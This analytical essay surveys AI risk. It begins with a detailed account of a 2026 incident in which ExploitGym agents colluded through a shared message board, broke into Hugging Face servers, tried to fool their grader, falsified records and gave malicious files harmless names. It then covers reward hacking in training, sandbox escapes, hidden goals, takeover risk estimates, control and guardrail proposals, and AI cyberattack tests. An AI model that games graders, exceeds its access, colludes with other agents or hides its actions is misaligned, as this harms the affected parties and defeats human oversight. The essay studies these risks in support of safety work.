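The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most detailed evidence so far of capable agents pursuing something their developer did not intend. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it from inside OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned.

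OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". To measure the limits of its models' abilities, OpenAI left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products and let some agents work for days. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

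OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. On 8 July, an agent that was stuck left a request for help in a shared software store, and others found it. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents took over servers and obtained some private data. Around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, nobody had built either model to misbehave.

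The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and OpenAI's grader would have accepted it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and took it to mean that a grader would check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they spent the next few days trying to learn how the grader worked in order to fool it.

We know about these motives from the agents' chains of thought. Among 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, about 60% seemed mainly to want to understand the grader or get its code, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the search for solutions, which it lists as a primary driver. In both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test, and the difference in emphasis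 may be small, since Wijk and colleagues found the two motives hard to separate and OpenAI agrees that worry about the grader kept many agents going.

Many of the agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds, so they had not mistaken it for part of the task. One justified continuing by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI quotes agents that refused to join and others that objected to particular tactics, but these refusals and objections rarely changed what happened. Of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

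In what appeared to be small trials, agents falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' stated reason was always to deceive the automated grader. The researchers found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, although a few agents gave malicious files harmless-looking descriptions.

### How far can we trust the inquiry?

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they used AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that the agents reading the transcripts had lied.

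The figures for motives came from this kind of analysis, and nobody checked them in detail. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable. Wijk and colleagues looked for the agents that had written a random sample of 100 messages, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

The agreed scope left out some of the most important questions, including how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also could not run the main model themselves. We have to rely on OpenAI for information about the effects of training, and OpenAI has an interest in how people see the incident.

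### What had training taught the agents?

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says cheating became more common during the training runs that produced the main model, and some of it earned rewards. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied the program and received a high score. Training then made similar behaviour more likely. Agents also tried to probe the surrounding computer systems more often during one of the runs.

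This is what we would expect if Belrose and Pope are right. The models learned what training rewarded, and nothing suggests that they resisted it. But the case is weaker evidence that AI is easy to control, because although OpenAI could shape the behaviour, it did not notice in time what it was rewarding.

The way the agents helped one another fits Gillen and Barnett's argument better. Many shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Some, usually when they had little time left or thought they had already spoiled their result, agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn from them. One wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this.

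OpenAI trains models to work together on a shared task through an official tool, and believes the unauthorised cooperation came from that training. A model that helps any agent it meets would do just as well in such training as one that helps only its assigned partners. Nobody intended the broader habit, and it became visible only when agents with different tasks found a way to communicate.

OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their work. The impossible tasks clearly mattered, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. But these conditions are not unusual. OpenAI admits that it is hard to ensure every problem in a large training run can be solved as intended, and its agents had been leaving one another messages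 during training since May.

### Does misbehaviour rise with capability?

Anthropic's figures for three of its Claude models do not fit the view that greater capability automatically makes models behave worse. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it was meant to stay. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox to give the models an opportunity to do this. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

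Mythos 5.2 is newer than Mythos 5 and better at finding software flaws, yet it went outside the sandbox less than a tenth as often. A more capable model can therefore behave better, at least in a test. The difference between 3.3% and 3.1% is too small to rank Opus 5.5 against Mythos 5.2. The figures also do not measure how often any of these models would misbehave in normal use, where the sandbox should be stronger. A model may also behave better when a task looks like a test.

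The conditions a model runs under can affect its behavior as much as the model itself does. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The rate of break-ins could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

A low rate can still be too high if there are many agents. If 100 agents each had an independent 3.1% chance of going out of bounds, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 96%. In July, one agent's discovery was enough to give hundreds of others a way in.

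There is also some evidence that models misbehave more the more work they do. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board if they had a larger reasoning budget, possibly because they had more time to look for alternatives after legitimate methods had failed. More capable models will get longer and harder tasks, so they may face such situations more often even if they behave no worse in each one.

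### Do errors become more coherent?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model that fails does the same wrong thing consistently, as it would if it were pursuing a wrong goal, or fails in a different way each time.

The researchers ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the errors into bias, the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance, the part that changes. For a numerical answer, the average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers 9 half the time and 15 the other half. Its average answer is 12, so the squared bias is 4. The variance is 9, and the total error is 13. "Incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance, in this case 9/13, or about 69%.

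Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but were often equally or less coherent on hard ones. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This counts against the idea that models turn into single-minded agents just by getting bigger. But incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise when bias falls, even if the model makes fewer errors of both kinds. Bias also does not have to come from a wrong goal, since a model that misunderstands a question may give the same wrong answer every time. Incoherent agents can still do a lot of damage together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face duplicated work, ignored one another's requests and crashed their own systems, but as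 a group they kept working on the same project for days.

### Why risk could rise even if behaviour improves

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, written before the Hugging Face incident, gives three reasons to expect more capable systems to be more dangerous. Models that can do more reasoning out of sight are more likely to deceive their developers without being caught, and training on long tasks may add to the problem. People will also give capable models more important work, more access and less supervision. Finally, a more capable model would be better at sabotaging research, escaping control or gaining power if it tried.

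Only the claim about deception implies that models will become more likely to have bad aims. Wider access and greater ability would increase the risk even if the rate of misbehaviour stayed the same or fell. If the rate dropped from 39% to 3.1% while the number of opportunities grew a hundredfold, there would be about eight times as many incidents, and each could be more serious.

The Redwood author also roughly guesses that an AI that made AI research three times faster would carry a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to about 5% for an AI that made research ten times faster, and to 25% for one that could just about automate the research completely. These guesses assume that the developer makes no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment, but still does things that are useful for other reasons. They are one person's judgement, and the author calls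 them very uncertain. Still, they show that someone who works on the problem expects risk to rise steeply over a fairly narrow range of abilities.

Redwood Research expects serious hidden misalignment to become plausible well before models are capable enough for the overall risk to be large. But if models continue to reason in text that people can read, hidden misalignment might become plausible only once models are already very capable and have wide access. Redwood Research thinks the risk would generally be much lower in that case.

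### Score-seeking and lasting hidden goals

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about score-seeking, or doing whatever seems likely to earn a high mark on the current task. A model with a lasting hidden goal would pursue the same aim from one task to the next, and might behave perfectly until it had a good chance of achieving it. Either score-seeking or a hidden goal could lead a model to break into a computer system, but they call for different precautions.

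A score-seeking model tends to expose its aim by cheating when that seems likely to raise its score, so developers can catch it with tasks that are impossible or easy to cheat on, and then change what they reward. Since the incident, OpenAI has been extending the training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely instead of looking for a way around it. A score-seeking model is "dangerous by default" in the limited sense that ordinary training gives it an aim that leads to harm in some circumstances, particularly when the grading is poor and the model has wide access. Greater capability makes its shortcuts more damaging. If it became able to take control of its own grading, instrumental convergence would also give it a reason to stop people from interfering.

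Developers would find a lasting hidden goal much harder to detect, because a capable model with such a goal would have a reason to do well in every test. A fall in measured misbehaviour could mean that training improved the model's aims, or that the model learned to behave well when tested. If such goals were common, developers would have good reason to presume that a highly capable model was dangerous even after it passed its tests.

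The Hugging Face transcripts contain many cases of score-seeking and no clear case of a lasting hidden goal. The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves for one another fits neither category neatly, but they described it openly in their reasoning, and it served their shared effort to beat the grader. However, an agent that was good at hiding its aims would not have written them down, and the investigators warn that their searches could have missed a few serious cases among more than a thousand very long transcripts.

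## Can an AI be highly capable without being dangerous?

An AI with no aims of its own would have none to hide, and some researchers think developers could build highly capable systems like this, or close to it. Others think a capable AI can do little damage as long as people decide what it has access to. Both groups reject the argument that a generally capable AI is dangerous unless training gives it the right values, but they disagree about what does make an AI dangerous.

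### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that researchers had modelled advanced AI too closely on human beings, as a single mind with goals. He expected a large collection of "comprehensive AI services" instead. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The kind of agent Bensinger fears pursues open-ended goals with no time limit.

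Drexler argues that a system's task can be limited without limiting its knowledge, and gives translation as one example. A translation service could become better than any human translator. It would probably need to know a great deal about the world, because translators have to understand what a text is about, but its job would end when it had produced the translation.

Larger projects can be divided among services, so the collection would be general even if no single service was. For a bridge, services could propose designs, simulate them and estimate their costs, while engineers chose between them. Services could also do AI research and develop new services, so the technology could improve very quickly without any one system rewriting itself.

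Drexler also argues against instrumental convergence using the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. People usually cite the thesis to show that a brilliant AI need not be kind, but it also implies that a brilliant AI can have a modest goal, which would give it little reason to seek power. This shows that such an AI is possible, but not that training would produce one.

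The most serious objection is that people want agents. By 2025 the leading companies were increasingly focused on building generalist agents, even though Drexler had argued that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling advantage over services and that competition would give companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. Users can also turn a question-answering system into an agent themselves with a few lines of scaffolding code.

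Drexler replies that the model always had room for agents as one product among many, and that other services could help people supervise them. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, written after the arrival of large language models, still recommends thinking about superintelligence partly as a set of AI systems that people can understand through their structure and the services they provide. This reasonably describes a hospital that uses one program to read scans and another to plan shifts, but it is less apt for a company that gives a single agent control of its email, accounts and servers. The same language model can do either kind of work, so whether it is "bounded" depends on how people set it up, and they can quickly change the setup.

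Separate systems may also combine in ways nobody planned. Drexler thought collusion between AI systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt, but he left open what would reliably stop a group of services from behaving like a single agent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved this way, but nearly all of them ran on the same model, which may have made cooperation easier than it would be among more varied services.

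### A system that predicts but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and several co-authors go further than Drexler. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they argue that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty.

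A chatbot trained on people's approval may learn to tell them what they want to hear. A Scientist AI should give the same estimate of a drug's side effects to the company selling the drug and to a patient, because its training would not reward it for pleasing people or getting them to do anything. Bengio and co-authors expect a Scientist AI to speed up research, including research on AI safety.

Users could also turn this system into an agent, and Bengio and co-authors accept that some people will build agents despite the risks. They therefore suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and a simple program would block the action if the chance was too high.

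The limit would have to be very low or take account of accumulated risk. Suppose the guardrail blocked any action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. If an agent took a million actions just below that limit, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. A guardrail also restrains only the agents connected to it, so it would not stop agents run by criminals or by developers who leave it out because they find it too slow.

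The other objection is that people could misuse the system's answers. A system that can predict which mutations make a virus harmless can presumably also predict which ones make it deadlier, and someone who wants to start an epidemic could use those predictions even if the system has no aims of its own. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, raised the same concern about AI services, which might be easier to control than an agent but could still be misused.

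The operator could apply the guardrail to answers as well as actions, and withhold any answer that would probably lead to harm. This would stop crude requests, but it would work less well when a vaccine developer and an attacker needed the same information, because the system would have to judge who was asking. It would not work at all if someone had the model's weights and removed the guardrail.

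A Scientist AI would be more useful against plans that nobody recognises as dangerous than against deliberate misuse. Bensinger worried that people might carry out an AI's plan without understanding what it would do. An honest predictor such as a Scientist AI would let them check beforehand. If the design worked, it would greatly reduce the danger from an AI's own aims and from well-meaning people's mistakes, but most of the danger from malicious people would remain.

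### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) thinks the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He uses "AGI" for a system that has all three at or above the level of top human experts, and wants governments to prevent anyone from building one.

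A system that lacks autonomy, generality or high intelligence leaves something for people to do or is easier to predict. A chess program may play moves that no human could predict, but it will only play chess. People cannot reliably predict even what kinds of things a general system will do. If it is also autonomous, nobody reviews each step, and if it is highly intelligent, people may be unable to stop it. Aguirre adds that only humans currently combine all three properties, so a machine that combined them could replace humans outright.

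These properties are less separate than their definitions suggest. Aguirre notes that a system that is 97% reliable at each step will complete a 20-step task about half the time. At 99.9% reliability, it will succeed about 98% of the time, and its users will have far less reason to watch over it. Aguirre believes earlier models behaved like tools partly by design, but largely because they were not competent enough to trust with complex actions. Making a general model more intelligent therefore tends to make it more autonomous, unless somebody decides otherwise.

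Systems with only two of the properties can still do serious harm. A general and intelligent model that only answers questions could help someone design a weapon. A narrow program that only finds and exploits software flaws could shut down many hospitals if it was good at this and acted on its own.

The hacking tools that spread in the autumn of 2026 are a real example of autonomy and generality without exceptional intelligence. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combined cheap, publicly available models with software that lets the models work as hacking agents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that these tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. The tools did damage because they were fast, thorough and cheap. Attackers reportedly used one of them, Artex, to compromise the European Commission.

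Aguirre expects systems outside the triple combination to be "highly disruptive", but thinks people can govern their risks as they govern those of other powerful technologies, whereas full AGI could end human control altogether. That view is plausible for the narrow hacking program, because people could repair the flaws it exploited while it remained unable to do anything else. It is less plausible for the question-answering model, because anyone with suitable scaffolding can supply the autonomy it lacks. The danger of such a system depends on how hard it would be to add the missing property.

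Aguirre wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which combines narrow AI and general AI of roughly average human ability with guaranteed control. The guarantee seems to contribute at least as much to safety as the absence of a third property. If developers could guarantee control over a system, it would matter less how many of the three properties it had.

Aguirre expects many of the risks of AGI to remain even if it reliably does what people want. Some of these risks come from what AGI would enable its owners to do. A few companies could use obedient systems to take over most of the economy, and a country that saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage might go to war.

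### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether an AI's capabilities will necessarily give it power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming agents. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

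"Power" here means roughly the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI that could run an electricity grid better than any engineer has no power over the grid until an operator connects it. Even then, the operator can limit its permissions, monitor it and install a system that cuts it off when something goes wrong. These are ordinary engineering methods, and none requires the AI to have good values.

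Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI takes effect slowly. In their account, a new method is invented, then developed into products, which people and organisations then decide whether to use, and each stage has its own speed limits. A model might design a promising drug overnight, but researchers would still have to make it, test it on patients and persuade a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

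They apply the same reasoning to misuse. A request for a persuasive email usually doesn't reveal whether the user is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, so training a model to refuse harmful requests will not solve the problem. They expect more from later defences, such as email filters and browsers that block malicious sites.

Some abilities, such as those used in the attack on Hugging Face, let a model get around these limits. Capability is still distinct from power, since a model with no network connection could not have carried out that attack. But to keep a capable model from gaining power, an operator has to be better at security than the model is at breaking it.

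*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects instead that Narayanan and Kapoor start from the claim that AI's impacts arrive gradually, infer that AI is continuous with past technologies, and then conclude that it is normal. Impacts might be gradual only at first. The objection is logically sound, although slow adoption today is still some evidence of slow adoption tomorrow. The paper's author thinks the original essay's policy conclusions may be right anyway, because if AI is abnormal, it is even more important not to slow down one's own defences.

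### The cyberattacks of 2026

Much of what happened in cybersecurity in 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin, it also found that the attackers exploited no new kind of weakness, their tools were noisy enough to detect easily, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agency's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), concludes that AI will probably not change what hostile groups want, but is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (CSIS, 2026) likewise calls the urgent problem mundane, because AI is mainly speeding up existing methods.

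Good practice could have stopped the attacks, but it didn't. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, has pointed out that organisations used to tolerate weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a large scale. A forgotten password or an unprotected connection might once have gone unnoticed for years, which helped keep people safe.

The argument from slow adoption also seems to apply poorly to criminals. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and show that a new system is reliable, but a criminal can tolerate a tool that fails 99 times out of 100. Attackers didn't wait for approval to adopt software originally meant for testing defences. David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

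A week after the NCSC's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, published a result that makes it harder to trust good practice. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that the network took five months to build and followed many best practices for defence. The models had to break in without human help, with their cyber safeguards switched off.

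| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do before in its simulated networks. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability.

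The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that nobody was defending the network, that it was smaller than most companies' networks, and that a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but considered it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks, especially those that don't meet recognised security standards. Such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

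The NCSC's two findings are compatible because they concern different models. The attacks it saw in the autumn relied on cheap models that anyone could get, while AISI tested some of the strongest models in the world. But models with public weights trail the best ones by an estimated four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. Good practice stopped nearly all AI-assisted attacks in late 2026, but it may have to become stricter to keep doing so. The NCSC already wants organisations to repair exposed systems within hours rather than days.

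Low prices would also make defences less protective. If real defences cut the success rate to one in a hundred and each attempt still cost $168, a successful break-in would cost about $17,000, a small sum for a criminal group that demands ransoms in the millions.

Capability seems to turn into power quickly when the target is a computer and a failed attempt has few consequences for the attacker. Physical bottlenecks give people more protection when an AI has to build a factory or test a new pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor's main recommendation, to make society more resilient, applies to both cases and is close to what the NCSC advises. Their expectation that society will have decades to adapt fits cybersecurity much less well.

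### What each position concedes

Drexler accepts that an open-ended agent could be dangerous and that services could help people build one. A bounded service could also be dangerous in the hands of "bad actors", and he expects services to make disruptive and addictive products possible. Boundaries reduce the risk that an AI will pursue aims of its own, but somebody has to maintain them and control who uses the service.

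Bengio and co-authors are more worried about agents. They think a highly capable agent built with current methods could be catastrophic even if its developer has good intentions. By proposing a guardrail, they concede that some developers may keep building agents.

Aguirre would call any highly autonomous, general and intelligent system dangerous, even if it obeyed its owners perfectly. He does not think humanity must rule out such systems forever. People might eventually choose to build them, but only after developing the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely, and only if humanity as a whole deliberately decides to.

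In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that by "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable. Their original essay described what they saw as the median outcome, and left open what would follow once AI was far more advanced than today. They have always accepted that people could misuse AI or deploy it carelessly, so on their view an ordinary capable model could be dangerous if institutions failed to restrain its users.

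In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan set a clearer limit on the theory, calling it correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. The 2025 essay had rejected scenarios in which AI suddenly takes off. Narayanan still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but says people should take recursive self-improvement seriously.

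In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams warns against dismissing the prospect that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, partly because people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. If that happened, decades of slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would be little evidence about the risk inside the company that built the AI, because the AI would already have access to computers, code and its own successors there.

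## Can a short test reveal general intelligence?

A developer that plans to stop before its models can automate AI research has to notice in time how capable they are. Any test covers only a small part of what a model might do, so testers have to infer the rest. People have argued since the earliest days of computing about how much one can infer from a few minutes or hours of testing.

### Turing's five minutes

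The best-known short test is a conversation. Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both trying to pass as human, and then, after a suggested five minutes, has to say which is which. The interrogator may bring up almost any subject, so a machine with only a few prepared answers should soon be easy to identify.

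Language models passed a version of this test in an experiment made public in 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes about 1,000 five-minute games among 284 people. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang. They took Meta's Llama 3.1, given similar instructions, for the human 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In a fifteen-minute version, they took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time and Llama 56%, so the models could imitate a person for longer than five minutes.

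Few researchers took this as proof of general intelligence, and the other results help explain why. Interrogators judged ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to be the human 23% of the time. They judged GPT-4o, which was far more capable but had no persona to play, to be the human 21% of the time. Without the persona, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36%, although the model was the same.

The interrogators also rarely tested what the models could do. They made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Interrogators were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, so a model had to hide much of its ability to win. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

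The experiment does show that models can deceive strangers in a short chat, which matters for safety. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more to find out whether models could keep up the longer deceptions that some frauds require.

### Do abilities rise together?

The case for short tests comes from research on human intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise the pattern as a common factor, called *g*. An hour of puzzles therefore gives some information about abilities that the puzzles do not test, and predicts school results and job performance moderately well.

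AI models show a similar pattern. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into a single index. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D scores 50%, and a model for which α(C − D) is 2 scores 88%. On the whole, the same models do well at both mathematics and programming; otherwise, one number per model would be a poor summary.

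Newer results show the same pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Ranking the models by how reliably they answered the questions on mathematics and symbols gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how reliably they answered the questions about images. The rank correlation is about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match.

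But that list includes small, cheap models as well as the best ones, and the small ones are worse at almost everything. Among the nine best models, the correlation is only about 0.7. A common factor may therefore partly reflect that larger and newer models have improved at everything at once, and it doesn't necessarily mean that they share a single underlying ability.

Evan Hubinger (2023), a researcher at Anthropic, relies on this sort of correlation in *RSPs are pauses done right*, which defends policies that stop development when tests reach certain results. Hubinger expects most dangerous capabilities to be so highly correlated that "measuring any of them should be okay", and adds that developers can check the correlation directly and change course if it turns out to be low.

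How accurately we can predict one ability from another depends on their correlation, r. Suppose both abilities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Once we know a model's score on one, our remaining uncertainty about the other has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). If the model is exactly average on the ability we measured, the chance that it is more than one standard deviation above average on the other is about 16% if the abilities are unrelated, 8% if r is 0.7 and 1% if r is 0.9.

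A correlation of 0.7 is therefore high enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but the strongest models, which a developer might have to pause, could still differ a good deal from what the test predicts. The correlation could also fall if developers trained a model heavily in one field, such as hacking. It can be checked only for abilities that somebody has thought to test. One commenter on Hubinger's essay expected any set of tests to become insufficient at some point, in ways nobody could predict.

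Some evidence points against a single score altogether. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often treated as an intelligence test, with their results elsewhere. A model that did better on the puzzles was not necessarily the one that users preferred, nor the one that did better at answering questions or writing code. They suggest dropping the idea of intelligence and measuring generality instead, as a model's expected performance over a whole range of tasks:

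generality(M) = E[f(t)], for tasks t drawn from Q

In this formula, f(t) is how well model M does on task t, and Q is the mix of tasks. Two models could both average 50% even if one passed every easy task and failed every hard one, while the other passed half the tasks at each level. Dhar and colleagues therefore also want to know how success falls as tasks get harder. This is more careful than using a single intelligence score, but somebody still has to choose the mix of tasks and decide which count as hard.

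### What a short test can miss

Difficulty is a problem because models and people find different things hard. Kelly and colleagues point out that AI has helped make progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, yet models can still fail to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Across 19 kinds of question, those that people found harder tended to be easier for models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

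We can't assume that a model that passes a calculus exam can count mugs, as we safely could with a person. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 93% for reliability on mathematics and symbols, but on images Hydrogen scored 48% and Sol 68%. The opposite mistake is more worrying for safety. Someone who watches a model miscount mugs may conclude that it could not break into a computer network.

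A second problem is that benchmark questions circulate online and can end up in training data, so a high score may show only that the model has memorized the answers. Kelly and colleagues therefore wrote new questions and kept 432 of the 544 private. Even so, in about 8% of the wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given, which had a detail changed.

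The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes a subtler form of this problem. Tasks with precise, checkable answers are the easiest to build tests from and the easiest to train models on. Test scores may therefore overstate what a model can do when nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like. The essay allows for exceptions, including some famous open problems in mathematics. A computer can check a proof, so AI's successes there are real discoveries, but they do not show how well a model would do at work that is harder to check.

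Some abilities also take time to appear. A new employee may be of little use in the first week but very useful after three months, once they have learned how the company works. A five-minute conversation cannot show whether a model would learn in this way. It could make a model that quickly forgets look as good as a colleague, or hide how much a model improves after working on something for a long time.

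### Is general intelligence all-or-nothing?

The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis raised a more basic doubt in 2023. Ruthenis defines general intelligence as the ability to form new concepts for anything unfamiliar and to make plans with them, and thinks a system either has this ability or lacks it. Ruthenis compares it to Turing-completeness, a property of computers. A machine that meets a fairly low requirement can run any program, given enough memory and time, while a machine that falls just short can't run some programs, however much memory and time it has.

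A system without this ability could still look very clever. If someone tells a language model that a nonsense word equals −1 and asks for a sum, it can answer by putting the new name into a method it already has for variables. Ruthenis thinks language models may do everything this way, using a vast stock of ready-made methods. If training did produce real general intelligence, it might at first have little influence on the model's behavior, and the model might already be dangerous by the time the change was obvious.

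A tester could try to detect the change by training a model only on what people knew up to a certain date and asking it to make the discoveries that came next. Ruthenis doubts this test would be very informative. If it covered a short period after that date, the model might succeed by combining existing ideas. If it covered a long one, most people would fail too, and a model that passed might be too capable to test safely.

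A critic of Ruthenis suggested leaving a whole scientific field out of the training data and seeing whether the model could reinvent it. The critic also expected the underlying abilities to grow fairly smoothly, without a sudden jump in what a system can do. The record since then gives this some support. Ruthenis took the lack of scientific breakthroughs from language models in 2023 as some evidence that they were not general, but models have now contributed to such breakthroughs. Either they did so by recombining known ideas, which would mean a system can achieve a great deal without general intelligence in Ruthenis's sense, or some of them already have it.

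Ruthenis would look inside the network, using tools that could detect the new ability as it formed. Nobody has shown that this ability is a single thing that can be found there. But if Ruthenis is right, a behavioural test of any length could give little warning.

### Three attempts to be exact

Part of the difficulty is that "general intelligence" is vague. In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a definition that includes a time limit. A system is a "one-hour AGI" if it does better on most cognitive tasks than most human experts given one hour per task. A one-minute AGI would answer questions about a short text better than most experts given one minute, and a one-month AGI would also outperform them on projects that take a month.

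The time limit applies to the human experts, so the AI might finish a month's work in an afternoon. A short test can therefore include long tasks, if the work does not depend on slow events such as a crop growing and somebody can check the result quickly. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues, against the related idea of time horizons, that time is a poor measure of difficulty. It took Claude Shannon about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but nobody would call the voyage three-fifths as hard. Ngo's definition can avoid this objection because it compares the AI with experts on the same tasks and need not treat all month-long tasks as equally hard. The word "most" makes the definition weaker for safety purposes, because a system could fall short of being a one-day AGI and still be better than any expert at the one task that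 matters.

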